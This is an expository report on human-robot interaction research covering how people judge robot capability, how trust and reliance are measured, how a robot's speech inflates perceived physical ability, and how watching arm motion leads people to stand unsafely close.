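# How people judge what a robot can and cannot do, and how the behaviour they watch biases the judgement

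## What a mental model of a robot is and how it is measured

People who share a room, a road or a workbench with a robot form beliefs about what it can do, how it will move next and what it is trying to achieve. Researchers in human-robot interaction call these beliefs a mental model. The beliefs matter because people act on them. For example, someone who thinks a robot arm will stay over its table might walk close past it, and someone who thinks the arm doesn't need watching might leave the room.

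Suppose a person watches a robot arm clear three cups from a table, carrying each one to a tray and setting it down safely. A glass vase remains, and the person has to decide whether to leave the arm alone with it. The person has seen three trajectories. A trajectory is the sequence of states and actions over one stretch of behaviour, and a state is the robot's situation at one moment, as its control system receives it (through camera images and joint angles, for instance). The person needs to know the arm's capability with the vase, meaning its success rate on that task under those conditions. The arm might succeed with cups 99 times in 100 but set this vase down safely only 60 times in 100. The person's estimate of the success rate is the perceived capability, and three successes with cups are weak evidence for it.

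The arm's policy is the rule by which it chooses an action in each state. Engineers can write a policy by hand or train one. A policy trained from recorded examples or by trial and error is called a learned policy.

If the person leaves the room, they are relying on the arm, whether or not they say they trust it. *Trust in automation* (2004), a widely cited review by Lee and See, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve someone's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability, and reliance as behaviour. Beliefs shape the attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to action only if circumstances such as a heavy workload or a lack of time don't prevent it. In this report, over-trust means relying on a robot more than its capability warrants, although Lee and See use "overtrust" for the attitude and "misuse"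 for the behaviour. One of their examples is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground.

How capable a robot needs to be depends on the consequences of failure. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, studied a task much like the vase scene. A robot arm cleared three water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass from a table. Each time it reached for an object, the participant could stay put or take the object themselves. The researchers told participants in advance how many points each outcome was worth. The last column below is calculated from these points. For the glass, staying put gains points on average only if 3 × *b* − 9 × (1 − *b*) is above zero, where *b* is the chance that the robot succeeds.

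| Object | Robot succeeds | Robot fails | Person steps in | Staying put pays if the chance of success is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water bottle | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| Fish can | 2 | −4 | 0 | 67% |
| Wine glass | 3 | −9 | 0 | 75% |

With these point values, it is sensible to leave a robot that succeeds 60% of the time to carry a bottle, but leaving it to carry the glass at the same success rate is over-trust.

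### Beliefs that can be wrong one at a time

*Folk-ontological stances toward robots and psychological human likeness* (2024) formally treats a mental model as a set of beliefs about the robot, *b*₁ to *b*ₙ, while allowing that some mental models may not consist of beliefs at all. The parts of the model that matter most to someone standing near a robot are how it will move, what it can do, and what it is trying to do. The person at the table may predict the arm's path to the vase to within a centimetre and still be wrong about whether the grip will hold. They may also be right about the grip but wrong about the goal, if they think the arm is clearing the table when it is only sorting objects by colour.

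*Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Brooks and Szafir, 2019) gives an example that isolates one part of a mental model, the person's beliefs about what the robot intends and how it will move next. People have to walk past an arm that is packing objects into a box. Someone who is confident that the arm will stay near the box takes the short way and narrowly misses the arm. Someone who suspects that the arm might change task and swing somewhere new keeps well away. The two could still have the same opinion of how well the arm packs.

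People let their beliefs about one part of a robot influence their beliefs about another. For example, they expect a robot that talks to be better at handling objects, though the two abilities have no technical connection. *Singing the Body Electric* (2024), which cites that finding, adds that people form a mental model before they interact with the robot, revise it as they use the robot, and can still have a wrong one afterwards. Some of the initial model comes from fiction and the press. *What you need to know about a learning robot* (2023) attributes false assumptions about capability partly to years of misleading media portrayals, and credits the psychologist Sara Kiesler with showing that social cues and humanlike movement also shape what people think a robot can do.

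### Performance and competence

The person at the table has seen the arm do one thing well and must guess whether it can do another. This kind of guess usually works with people. In his September 2017 essay *The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI*, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, described how it goes wrong with machines. He used "performance" for what an observer sees and "competence" for the wider ability the observer infers from it. A stranger who gives clear directions in a foreign city probably also knows how to pay for the bus. If a shop assistant sends a customer to the garden tools for an electrical fitting, that assistant is not worth asking about bathroom fixtures. People judge robots and AI systems in the same way, and credit them with everything that a person who performed the same task could do, but Brooks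 wrote that "human style generalizations just do not apply".

The inference works for people because related human abilities go together. Someone who can carry three cups has also handled glass, knows that it breaks, feels an object start to slip and slows down for a tall one. A robot arm can carry cups without any of this. Its policy may close the gripper to about the width of a cup and lift. That works for many cups, but an observer who watches it learns little about whether the arm could carry a vase with a narrow neck.

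In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise* (2015), Brooks observed that chess programs could beat every human player but could not explain why one move was better than another, or teach the game except by serving as an opponent. He later turned this observation into a law in *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which states that people who see an AI system perform a task immediately estimate its general competence, and that their estimate is usually far too high.

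Parts of Brooks's 2017 account are out of date. His main example was software that could label a photograph "people playing Frisbee in a park" but could not answer whether a Frisbee is edible, and present-day models that take in both images and text answer such questions easily. His description of machines as extremely narrow also dates from that year. His claim about observers requires only that machines have different combinations of abilities from humans, however narrow the machines are. He bases it on long experience and reports no measurement of how large the error is or how often it occurs.

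People sometimes underestimate a robot too. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the robot could handle every object on the table, but inexperienced participants still stopped it from moving the wine glass because they were afraid the glass would fall and break. Some of this was ordinary caution, since under the study's scoring a participant who thought the robot had a 70% chance of success would have been right to step in.

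### Why a learned policy is harder to judge

When engineers program an arm by hand, they choose the range of widths the gripper accepts, the maximum load and the region in which the arm may move. At least some of these limits are written down, so a user can look them up or ask. A trained robot comes with no such list. Training adjusts a large number of internal values until the robot's actions are good enough in the training situations. The robot's limits are a by-product of those situations, and they aren't written down because nobody chose them. Testing is therefore needed to find out whether the vase is within them.

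Testing takes a long time. In *Rodney Brooks' Three Laws of Robotics* (2024), Brooks estimated that it takes ten years or more to get from a laboratory demonstration to a product that works 99.9% of the time and has well-characterised limitations. This is a rule of thumb for robot technologies in general, drawn from his almost five decades in the field. Outsiders often have only demonstration videos to go on, and Brooks warned that these don't show how general a solution is or how many takes the filming needed. He added that some show a robot under remote control or at several times its real speed.

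Hindemith, Vollmer and colleagues (2020), in *Why robots should be technical*, found in an online study that telling people about the technical concepts behind a robot improved their mental models of it. If the robot runs a learned policy, such an explanation can cover how the parts of the system fit together, but not which objects the robot will drop, because the engineers do not know that either. A developer may also retrain the policy, which can make a previously accurate mental model out of date.

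### Ways of measuring a mental model

The most direct test of a mental model is to show a person a situation and ask what the robot will do next. Predictions are easy to score because they are either right or wrong. Brooks and Szafir used such a question as a check in their experiment, showing participants a sample position on a grid and asking which direction an agent would move. But a prediction test covers only the situations the experimenter thought to include, and only the part of the mental model that the question addresses. For example, correctly predicting that the arm will reach for the vase from the left doesn't show whether a person expects the arm to keep hold of it. People can also predict correctly for the wrong reason and fail as soon as the situation changes.

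Ratings are easier to collect and far more common. Kohn, de Visser and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement of Trust in Automation*, counted thirty measures of trust across questionnaires, behaviour and bodily signals such as heart rate. Researchers most often used a scale they had made themselves, in many cases with a single question about how far the participant trusted the system. Such a scale reduces a lot of information to one number. Chen and colleagues used a better-established set of four questions, which ask how far the participant can predict the robot's behaviour from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. The researchers then averaged the answers. A participant who answers 6, 6, 2 and 2 on the seven-point scale gets the same score as one who answers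 4 throughout, although the first has serious doubts about new situations and the second has no strong opinion. The third question matters most for the vase, and the average hides the answer to it. *From Trust in Automation to Trust in AI in Healthcare* (2025) notes that questionnaires are also affected by faulty recall and that their results only imperfectly match what people do.

Another approach is to infer people's mental models from what they do. Connor Brooks and Szafir tested this with a simulated agent. They recruited 102 people online, used data from ten to tune the method and tested it on the other 92. Each participant moved a figure across a grid to a goal on the far side, past an agent that started near the middle. The agent stood still, moved at random, headed for a fixed goal or chased the participant. Before each set of trials, the researchers told participants which of these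 it would do, gave them a practice round and repeated the explanation until they answered a prediction question correctly. The researchers therefore knew what each participant believed and could check whether a computer could infer that belief from the participant's path alone.

The calculation starts from a model of how people choose. For every candidate belief *m*, the computer works out the value *Q* of each possible move *a* in state *s* to somebody who holds that belief, counting 30 points for reaching the goal and a cost of 3 points per move. It assumes that people make better moves more often:

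P(*a* | *s*, *m*) = exp(*Q*(*s*, *m*, *a*)) / *Z*

Here *Z* is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Multiplying these probabilities along the path gives the probability of the whole path under each belief. Since the method initially treats the four beliefs as equally likely, the best guess is the belief under which the path is most likely. For instance, a long detour wastes points if the agent stands still but is a reasonable precaution if it gives chase.

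The computer picked the right belief in 45.2% of cases, compared with 25% by chance, and the right one was among its top two in 78.5%, compared with 50% by chance. Most of its mistakes came from confusing the stationary agent with the one that had a fixed goal, or the random agent with the chaser. The paths showed whether a participant thought it safe to pass right beside the agent, but little about why. The test was also favourable, because there were only four possible beliefs, all known beforehand, and participants were assumed not to change their minds along the way. Likewise, someone watching the person at the table could tell from the hovering that this person doubts the arm, but would have trouble telling whether they expect it to drop the vase or swing sideways.

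Researchers can also record whether people rely on the robot. Reliance is the outcome that matters in practice, but it depends on the stakes as well as on what people believe about the robot. In the model that Chen and colleagues fitted to their data, the probability that a person does not intervene rises with the points they expect from not intervening. By that formula, a person who gives the robot the same 60% chance of success with either object lets it take a bottle about 65% of the time and the wine glass about 14% of the time. Participants behaved in line with this, and let the robot attempt the bottles even when their trust was low. *Psychophysiological markers of trust in automation* makes the same objection: one person may rely on a system because they think it trustworthy and another may do so while doubting it, and the behaviour looks the same. People may also hand over a task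 to a machine they do not much trust because they think they would do worse themselves.

Reported trust and reliance tend to rise together, but according to *A review of mathematical models of human trust in automation*, the strength of the relationship varies widely. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* cites several studies in which reliance did not match reported trust, including one that coined the term "trust reliance paradox".

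Chen and colleagues saw a version of this in their main experiment, which compared a robot that moved the bottles first and the glass last with one that started with the glass. The robot never failed in either condition. Online, 201 participants watched videos, and another 20 worked beside a real arm. With the real arm, people stepped in to save the glass at a 71% lower rate when the bottles came first, although each group had only ten people, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Online, the rate was 31% lower. Yet average reported trust over the task did not differ significantly between the two conditions. The researchers explain this by suggesting that early successes raise trust more than late ones, so people who saw the robot manage the glass at the start gained enough trust to offset the more frequent interventions in their group. With questionnaires alone, the study would have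 found almost no effect of the order, even though the order changed how often people stopped the robot.

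## First impressions: a robot that talks and a robot that moves fast

People often judge a robot on much less evidence than Chen and colleagues' participants had. Someone who watches a single video of a robot at work sees only one performance, along with features that may be irrelevant to the job, such as a voice. A group at Carnegie Mellon University measured how speech and speed affect perceived capability. All of their participants watched videos of HERB, a robot with two arms on a mobile base.

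### Speech and physical work

In *Effects of Speech On Perceived Capability* (2014), Cha, Dragan and colleagues reported an online experiment with 48 people. In the videos, the robot HERB came into a kitchen, took a ready meal out of a microwave and left, while an actor washed dishes nearby. The four versions differed in whether HERB carried the meal off or dropped it and left without reacting, and in whether it chatted with the actor about a sports game or stayed silent. Each participant watched two versions and rated the robot in each from 1 to 7 on how capable it was of 14 physical jobs, including laundry, tidying up, lawn work and child care. They also rated its social abilities, such as understanding emotions.

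Participants rated the robot that chatted 3.32 points higher on the social list. They also rated it 0.58 points higher on the physical list (5.20 against 4.62), although talking about sport doesn't make a robot better at physical tasks such as laundry. When they had to choose the more physically capable robot, they chose the talking one 62% or 65% of the time (the paper gives both figures).

*Perceived Robot Capability* (Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2015) describes a larger version of the experiment. It added a second kind of speech, in which HERB warns the actor about its movements ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"). There were now eight videos, and each participant again saw two. The researchers recruited 225 people and kept 186 after removing those who failed questions about the videos or had taken part in an earlier study with the robot. A robot that spoke scored 0.39 points higher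 on the physical list than a silent one, and participants chose it as the more physically capable 60% of the time. This result probably does not independently confirm the first. Both papers give the same average age, spread of ages and average familiarity with robots, to two decimal places, so the 48 people were probably among the 225.

The papers suggest that people regard housework as trivial and conversation as a sign of intelligence, so they assume that a machine that can converse can also do housework. Part of the effect may be more reasonable, because the physical list included child care and acting as an alarm system, and a robot that can talk might well be better at both. The papers report only the average over all 14 jobs, so the effect on laundry alone is unknown.

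Whether HERB dropped the meal affected participants' ratings about three times as much as whether it spoke. In the larger experiment, they rated its physical capability 5.30 on average when it succeeded and 4.04 when it failed. One successful trip to the microwave was enough for people to rate HERB well above the middle of the scale on a list that included pet care and lawn work. The researchers explain that they used videos partly because HERB could not perform the microwave task reliably, so the people who saw it succeed were also judging from a good take.

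The kind of speech seemed to matter too. When HERB succeeded, participants rated it higher if it had chatted (5.59) than if it had given warnings (5.18). When it dropped the meal, they rated it lower if it had chatted (3.93) than if it had given warnings (4.14). This reversal is only suggestive, because the interaction between the factors was not statistically significant. In their comments, participants said that the warnings "revealed its limitations", and that failing to acknowledge a dropped meal seemed at odds with such humanlike conversation. Several also found the warnings tiresome. Ayaz, de Visser and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a real robot, the humanoid Pepper, which held conversations and made joint decisions with 50 people. Its errors made people more suspicious, especially when it was an expressive conversation partner, but the experiment did not involve physical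 work.

### Speed

For the speed study, also in the 2015 paper, the group recruited 20 people and kept 14. Each watched HERB fetch the meal twice, once in 2.3 minutes and once in half that time. Participants noticed the difference, but rated the fast robot only slightly more capable of the physical jobs, and the gap was not statistically significant. Some said the robot was still too slow, and others said its speed had no bearing on other tasks. The group calls this under-perception, meaning that a real improvement in a robot does not improve what people think of it, and calls the effect of speech over-perception.

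| What the researchers varied (2015) | Participants | Average physical ratings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HERB carries the meal off, or drops it | 186 | 5.30 and 4.04 | 1.27 |
| HERB speaks, or is silent | 186 | 4.74 and 4.35 | 0.39 |
| HERB is fast, or slow | 14 | 4.00 and 3.66 | 0.34 |

The contrast between speech and speed is weaker than the two labels suggest, because the differences are almost the same size. A gap of a third of a point is much harder to detect with 14 people than with 186. The researchers also tested whether the effect of speed was negligible, setting the limit at 0.3 points, but the averages they report differ by more than that.

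It is also debatable whether the participants were wrong about speed. Those who said that speed had no bearing on other tasks were right, because a robot that fetches a meal in half the time is no more likely to fold a shirt properly.

### How a skill becomes an impression

Cha and colleagues use these results to build a framework that links what a robot can do to what people think it can do. They separate physical from social capability, and individual skills from overall capability. A new skill changes observers' opinions only if they notice it, and they may not notice a better microphone, for example. They must also think the skill is relevant, and the participants did not think speed was. A skill of one kind can also raise observers' opinions of the other kind of capability, as when speech raised participants' opinions of the robot's ability to do physical work.

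In this framework, both underestimating and overestimating a robot reduce acceptance. Owners who underestimate a cleaning robot may not let it handle their possessions, and may stop using it. Owners who overestimate it will be disappointed, and will trust it less when it fails. When someone supervises a robot, overestimating it can also lead to over-trust, such as leaving the arm alone with the vase. Overestimation is easier to discover because the robot will sooner or later fail in front of the person, whereas an owner who never lets it touch the crockery won't learn that it could have done so safely.

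### Setting expectations beforehand

One remedy is to tell people what to expect. Paepcke and Takayama (2010), in *Judging a bot by its cover*, tested this at Willow Garage, a robotics company in California. The 24 participants met either Pleo, a toy dinosaur, or AIBO, Sony's robot dog, after the researchers had set their expectations high or low. People with low expectations were less disappointed and rated the robot's competence higher.

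This result is useful to a manufacturer that wants satisfied customers, but it doesn't show that modest descriptions make people judge robots more accurately. The robots were the same in both conditions, so the participants seem to have rated them partly against their expectations. Someone who expects little and is pleasantly surprised could overestimate the robot. The size of the effect is also uncertain, because there were only 24 participants spread over two robots and two levels of expectation.

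Low expectations can affect what people do as well as how they rate a robot. In an experiment by Laurel Riek of UC San Diego, described in an article from UC Santa Cruz, people worked with a mobile robot to hang a large banner. The researchers had programmed the robot to make mistakes, such as dropping its end. Participants who had heard that the robot might malfunction recovered more quickly from the errors.

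More recent experiments have used the robot's own behaviour to set expectations. Yadollahi, Doğan and colleagues (2025), in *Expectations, Explanations, and Embodiment*, ran two online studies with 600 people in total. Participants first watched a two-minute video of a robot working in a restaurant, either flawlessly or with blunders such as shutting down mid-task. In the second study, they then saw the robot fail at something new, and in half of the cases it explained why. The explanations improved people's opinions of Furhat, a stationary robot with an expressive projected face, most of all when the first video had set low expectations. They made little difference for Pepper, whose face does not move.

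A robot can also describe its own capabilities. In *What Can You Say to a Robot?* (2025), 120 people each had three spoken, in-person interactions with a humanoid robot in a restaurant setting. People preferred the robot when it told them what it could do without being asked, and they spoke to it more conversationally. The experiment measured understanding by asking participants whether they felt they understood the robot's behaviour, which can't show whether they understood it correctly.

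### Explaining how the robot works

Hindemith and colleagues tested whether people understood a robot after watching videos of a person teaching it the names of objects. The study had 122 participants. The robot had three limitations that a newcomer would not guess. It recognised objects only by printed markers stuck to them, accepted only exact phrases, and needed the steps in a fixed order.

One group saw only the interaction. A second group first watched a video that explained the robot's components and their limits. A third saw the interaction with a display of the robot's internal state, including its camera image, the words it had recognised and an icon for the current step. The fourth group had both the video and the display. Everyone then watched three failures and had to say what caused them. In one, the person turned the marker away from the camera. In another, they said "It is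 a cup", but the robot accepted only "This is a cup". In the third, they named the object before showing it.

Across all three failures, only the group with both kinds of help did significantly better than the group with neither. The explanatory video alone helped only with the marker failure, and the display alone did not help with any of them. The researchers think that viewers who did not know what the coloured boxes and icons meant found them confusing, while viewers who had only the explanation could not see what the robot was doing when it failed.

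The marker failure was by far the easiest to explain. The researchers thought this was because it was visible in the video and people had experience with QR codes. To explain the other two failures, participants mostly had to think back to an earlier video in which everything worked. People who explained all three failures rated the robot less humanlike and more usable than people who explained none. General interest in technology made no significant difference.

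All three limitations were rules the programmers had written, so the explanatory video could list them, which would not be possible for a learned policy. The display may be easier to transfer to a robot with a learned policy, because such a robot can also show its camera image and the words it has recognised.

### Six weeks with a shoe rack

People who use a robot regularly can also correct their mental models by themselves. For *Mental Models of a Mobile Shoe Rack* (2021), Rueben, Klow and colleagues put a real robot in a yoga class to store people's shoes. It did not look like a person or an animal. Over six weeks, the researchers interviewed six participants a total of 28 times and changed the robot's rules every two weeks.

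Participants differed in how quickly they revised their mental models to make better predictions. Some of their ideas came from existing mental models of other things, and some from imagination. They also tested how the robot would react. Even so, they credited it with senses in places where it had no visible sensors, and they had to judge whether it was autonomous or remotely controlled. Evidently, people can imagine abilities that a robot may lack even when it doesn't look human.

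The study was designed to generate hypotheses, and its sample of six is too small to show how often any of this happens. But the changing rules resemble what owners face when a developer retrains a learned policy. According to *Toward Trustworthy Physical AI for Human Interaction* (2026), an overview of research on trust in robots, the effects of novelty on first impressions take weeks to fade, so a ten-minute experiment is weak evidence of an owner's opinion after two months.

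Designers can correct some mistaken beliefs about a robot's senses by changing how it looks. Wang, Phatak and colleagues (2025), in *Indicating Robot Vision Capabilities with Augmented Reality*, tested visual cues that show how much of its surroundings a robot can see. Deeper eye sockets, one of these cues, made people's judgements of the robot's field of view more accurate, and a manufacturer could build them into the head.

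### Humanoid bodies and fluent speech since 2025

HERB did not look much like a person, and in 2015 Cha and colleagues described realistic dialogue as a challenge for robots. Many robots now have humanoid bodies, and language models can supply the conversation. In Ars Technica's *The skeptic’s guide to humanoid robots going viral on the Internet* (2026), Jonathan Hurst, a cofounder of the humanoid-robot company Agility Robotics, said that people who see a humanoid dance assume it can do everything a human dancer can. He said that a robot arm making the same moves just looks cool. This is an expert's opinion, and experiments so far support only parts of it.

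Body shape affects what people expect of a robot. In *Bot Appétit!* (2025), participants in a virtual-reality kitchen looked at motionless robots and imagined working with them. They tended to regard larger robots as more competent, but were not correspondingly more willing to work with them. In *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025), participants judged three household robots that differed in how human they looked, and appearance influenced which abilities they attributed to the robots. Both studies were exploratory, and the second calls for a further study to confirm its findings.

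People also act on these expectations. *Does the Appearance of Autonomous Conversational Robots Affect User Spoken Behaviors* (2025) analysed conversations with real robots at a conference and found that visitors used more complex sentences with the very humanlike ERICA than with the less humanlike TELECO. They may have assumed that ERICA could understand more, but that would not show whether they would also have trusted it with a physical task, such as carrying a tray of glasses.

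The way a robot talks can influence how human it seems even more than its body does. *Talking Robots*, a 2025 conference abstract, used a language model to give two robots, Buddy and Atlas, different styles of speech. People rated either robot as more human when its style came from words associated with a large humanoid than when the style was childlike. There is reason to be cautious about this result, because Huang and Moore (2024) found in an earlier experiment that a robot's face and voice affected how warm it seemed at first, while the job it was doing had more influence on how competent it seemed.

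None of these experiments repeats the HERB comparison with a current robot, asking people about the same physical jobs with the voice on and off. The HERB result matters more now than in 2015, because how well a robot talks has become a poorer guide to what else it can do. The humanoid in the restaurant experiment with 120 people, for instance, used GPT-4 to compose its replies, and a developer can add such a model to a robot without improving its grip.

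Ideally, such a comparison would use a robot in the same room. *Toward Self-Repairing Ubiquitous Robots Using Goal-Oriented Agentic AI in Human-Robot Interactions* (2026) reports a small study in which a robot talked people through repairing a lamp. The average rating for trust and competence was 4.87 with the physical robot, compared with 5.74 in an earlier online version. The physical task was also harder, since people had to handle wires and remember spoken instructions, so the robot's presence may not fully explain the lower rating. If people do rate robots higher on a screen, HERB's ratings are probably too high, but the gap between the talking and the silent robot could still be about right.

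## Learning to predict a robot arm that does not move like a human arm

Someone working beside HERB needs to know where its arm will go next more than whether it could do the laundry. In *Familiarization to Robot Motion*, Dragan and Srinivasa (2014) tested whether people learn to predict the arm's motion by watching it, and how close to it they are then willing to stand. Both researchers also worked on the speech experiments with HERB. Participants watched videos of the robot in all three experiments, and in the third they also stood next to the real one.

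### Natural and predictable motion

Dragan and Srinivasa call motion predictable if it matches what the observer expected the robot to do. Motion is natural if people can predict it before they have seen the robot move. Familiarization means showing people how the robot moves in different situations so that they learn to predict it. Unnatural motion might therefore become predictable after familiarization, and the experiments tested how predictable it becomes.

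Knowing which object the robot will reach for isn't enough to predict how its arm will move. Each of HERB's arms has seven joints, so it can bring its hand to the same bottle in many ways. A person can see this with their own arm by resting a hand on a table and raising the elbow without moving the hand.

According to a theory in psychology, people expect others to reach their goals by the most efficient means, and they expect the same of robots. Engineers can apply this by giving the robot an objective function to minimise. If the function matches the observer's idea of efficiency, the robot's motion will be predictable. The difficulty is finding out what people consider efficient.

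### What the arm minimises

HERB's planning program, CHOMP, starts with a rough trajectory and adjusts it repeatedly to lower its cost, which usually takes a second or two. For a trajectory ξ, the cost is

*C*(ξ) = *C*prior(ξ) + λ *C*obs(ξ)

The second term is higher for trajectories that come close to obstacles, and λ sets how much this counts. The first term measures efficiency:

*C*prior(ξ) = ∫ ‖ξ′(*t*)‖² d*t*

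The program calculates the penalty for a movement by squaring the speed of each joint, adding the squares and summing the result over the whole movement. Short, steady movements therefore have the lowest penalties, and every joint counts equally.

For the less natural version, the researchers gave each joint its own weight, using a matrix *W*:

*C*priorW(ξ) = ∫ ξ′(*t*)ᵀ *W* ξ′(*t*) d*t*

The researchers set low weights for the shoulder joints and high weights for the wrist joints, so the robot moved its shoulder more and its wrist less, which is the opposite of how people reach for things.

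An invented example with two joints shows how the weights can reverse the robot's choice. Suppose two movements both bring the hand to the bottle, each in one unit of time at a steady speed. A movement's total is the sum of each joint's weight times the square of the angle that joint turns through. With weights of 0.5 for the shoulder and 2 for the wrist, the first movement's total is 0.5 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6² = 0.80.

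| Movement | Shoulder turns by | Wrist turns by | Cost with weights 1 and 1 | Cost with weights 0.5 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly wrist | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.80 |
| Mostly shoulder | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 0.40 |

With equal weights, the robot makes the wrist movement, and with the new weights it makes the shoulder movement. Both are efficient by the robot's measure. But turning the shoulder swings the whole arm, while turning the wrist moves only the hand, so someone who expects the wrong movement may also misjudge where it is safe to stand.

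### Thirteen examples of a fairly natural motion

The first experiment used equal weights. The researchers recruited 25 people online and showed them HERB reaching for a bottle on a table. They marked a grid of 15 bottle positions, 15 cm apart, and used 13 of them as examples, starting with the simplest reaches. They told participants to try to learn how the robot moves. Sessions took 50 minutes on average.

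Participants took the same test before and after the examples. In each of six situations, they saw a picture of HERB with the bottle in place and spent a minute imagining how the arm would move. They then watched videos of three reaches and chose the one that matched what they had expected, or "none". The three reaches differed by at least 20 cm at the hand or the elbow, because smaller errors would hardly matter to someone working nearby. Participants never found out which answers were right.

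Participants recognised HERB's actual motion 62% of the time before the examples and 77% afterwards. Guessing among the three videos would give 33%, so the motion was already fairly natural, and the examples made it more predictable. After watching 13 reaches across one table, participants still got nearly a quarter of the answers wrong.

Accuracy was highest, at 84%, in the two test situations that had also been among the examples. It did not improve in the two situations with bottle positions that the researchers had left out of the examples. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that what people learn may not carry over well to new situations. The evidence is weak, because the experiment had only two situations of each kind and the differences between the kinds were not statistically significant.

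Participants said the examples helped them predict how HERB would move in a new situation, and they were confident that they could do so. Both ratings averaged 5.76 out of 7. Yet their accuracy had not improved for new bottle positions. A supervisor who trains staff to work beside a robot should therefore test their predictions, since staff who say they now know how the arm moves may be wrong.

### More than twice as many examples of a less natural motion

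For the second experiment, the researchers switched to the weights that favour the shoulder. They recruited 25 new people and excluded one who failed the attention questions. Before seeing any examples, participants picked the robot's actual motion 34% of the time, about what guessing would give. After 13 examples, they picked it 48% of the time.

The examples improved accuracy by almost the same amount in both experiments (15 and 14 percentage points), so the group that watched the less natural motion, which had started far behind, did not catch up.

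In some test situations, one of the wrong answers was the reach HERB would have made with equal weights. Participants' accuracy in these situations rose from 29% to 43% after the examples, but 48% of their answers were still the equal-weight reach, even though all 13 examples had shown the robot moving differently. Participants may have been reasoning from how their own arms move.

More examples did not close the gap. The researchers showed 21 examples to one further group and 29 to another, with about 25 people in each. Final accuracy did not rise with the number of examples, and it was lowest in the group that saw 29, particularly in situations that had been among the examples. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that people who see many examples may settle on a general rule that is less accurate than their memory of particular cases. They also say the extra examples may have been confusing, or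 the drop may have been due to chance.

The drop was statistically significant in one of two analyses and narrowly missed significance in the other. Judging by the number of answers analysed, the comparison also pooled the tests from before and after the examples, so the drop may partly reflect differences between the groups that existed from the start. The lack of improvement is the more useful result. A company with an arm that moves unnaturally at a shared workbench would probably gain more by changing how the arm moves than by lengthening the training.

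### Standing next to the robot

In the third experiment, 16 people from the local community came to the laboratory. The researchers marked the floor every 5 inches (13 cm), starting right next to HERB. The arm was in its starting position, and the experimenter said that it was about to reach for the bottle. Participants had to stand beside the robot, as close as they could while still feeling confident that the arm would not hit them. They did this once before watching the example videos and once after. Eight watched the more natural motion and eight the less natural one.

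Before the videos, participants stood about 33 inches (84 cm) from the arm on average, and one stood only 20 inches (51 cm) away, although the arm could touch a person 45 inches (114 cm) away. After the videos, they stood 7.35 inches (19 cm) closer on average. The researchers treat this as an increase in comfort, but participants' own comfort ratings hardly changed (6.52 out of 7 before and 6.56 after). A questionnaire alone would have missed the change in behaviour, as with Chen and colleagues' wine glass.

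After the videos, eight of the 16 participants stood closer than was safe, five from the natural group and three from the other group. They over-trusted the arm, because they relied on it to stay out of a space where it might hit them. The increase since the first attempt narrowly missed statistical significance (*p* = 0.059).

People who could predict the arm better ended up in more danger from it, and the averages help to explain why. After the videos, participants stood on average 5.06 marks from the robot in the natural group and 5.5 in the other. Dragan and Srinivasa note that these averages were very close to the actual safe distances, so participants as a group had judged the arm's path well. But when a group's average position is at the edge of the danger zone, about half its members will be inside it. Before the videos, people were unsure what the arm would do and kept a margin that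 covered their errors. The videos made them more confident, so they gave up most of that margin, but individuals were still off by several inches.

The instructions contributed to this by asking people to stand as close as they dared. Few workplaces would ask that, although a cramped bench or a production target could have the same effect. The study also had no group that stood beside HERB twice without watching the videos in between, so some participants may have moved closer simply because they had got used to the room and the robot.

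Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that less predictable motion might sometimes be safer, because it could prevent over-trust. Their data give this little support, since two participants account for the difference between the two motions, and how natural the motion was had no significant effect on where participants stood. An unpredictable arm also keeps people away only if they realise they cannot predict it. Someone who confidently expects a wrist movement could stand where the shoulder is about to swing the arm. For a robot that stays in one place, a line on the floor at the limit of its reach would protect people without making the arm harder to predict.

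These experiments tested one robot on one reaching task, and the unnatural motion differed from human reaching only in how the arm divided the movement among its joints. A robot can also be hard to predict because it pauses or speeds up at odd moments, and people might learn those patterns more or less easily. The conditions also favoured learning, since participants had instructions to learn, a well-ordered set of examples and a first test that showed them what to look for. The researchers expect familiarization to have similar limits in everyday use.

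### Human looks and human movement

HERB looks like a machine and, in the second experiment, it also moved unlike a person. Psychologists have studied appearance and motion separately. In *The role of appearance and motion in action prediction*, Saygin and Stadler (2012) used videos of Repliee Q2, an android modelled on a particular woman. One set showed the android with its human-like exterior. A second showed it with its wiring and metal limbs exposed, making movements that matched the first set frame by frame. A third showed the woman herself performing the same actions, such as drinking from a cup or wiping with a towel.

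Sixteen people watched two-second clips in which the picture disappeared for 400 milliseconds partway through. When it came back, the action resumed either at the correct point or as if only 100 or as many as 700 milliseconds had passed. Participants judged whether the timing was right. The table shows how often they wrongly accepted the mistimed clips.

| Where the action resumed | Exposed robot | Android | Human |
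|---|---|---|---|
| Not far enough along (100 ms) | 43% | 33% | 31% |
| Too far along (700 ms) | 35% | 38% | 41% |

Participants accepted the lagging clips more often with the exposed robot, as if they had imagined its action continuing more slowly while it was out of sight. The android made exactly the same movements, so the difference between the two must have come from appearance. But looking human did not make the action easier to predict. Participants made fewer errors in one direction and more in the other, and the three did not differ significantly overall. When the timing was correct, participants did barely better than chance with all three.

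If the same thing happens in the workplace, someone who briefly looks away from a mechanical-looking arm may expect it to have moved less far than it has. A study of 16 people watching short clips is weak evidence for this, especially as some of the gaps in the table are only a few percentage points.

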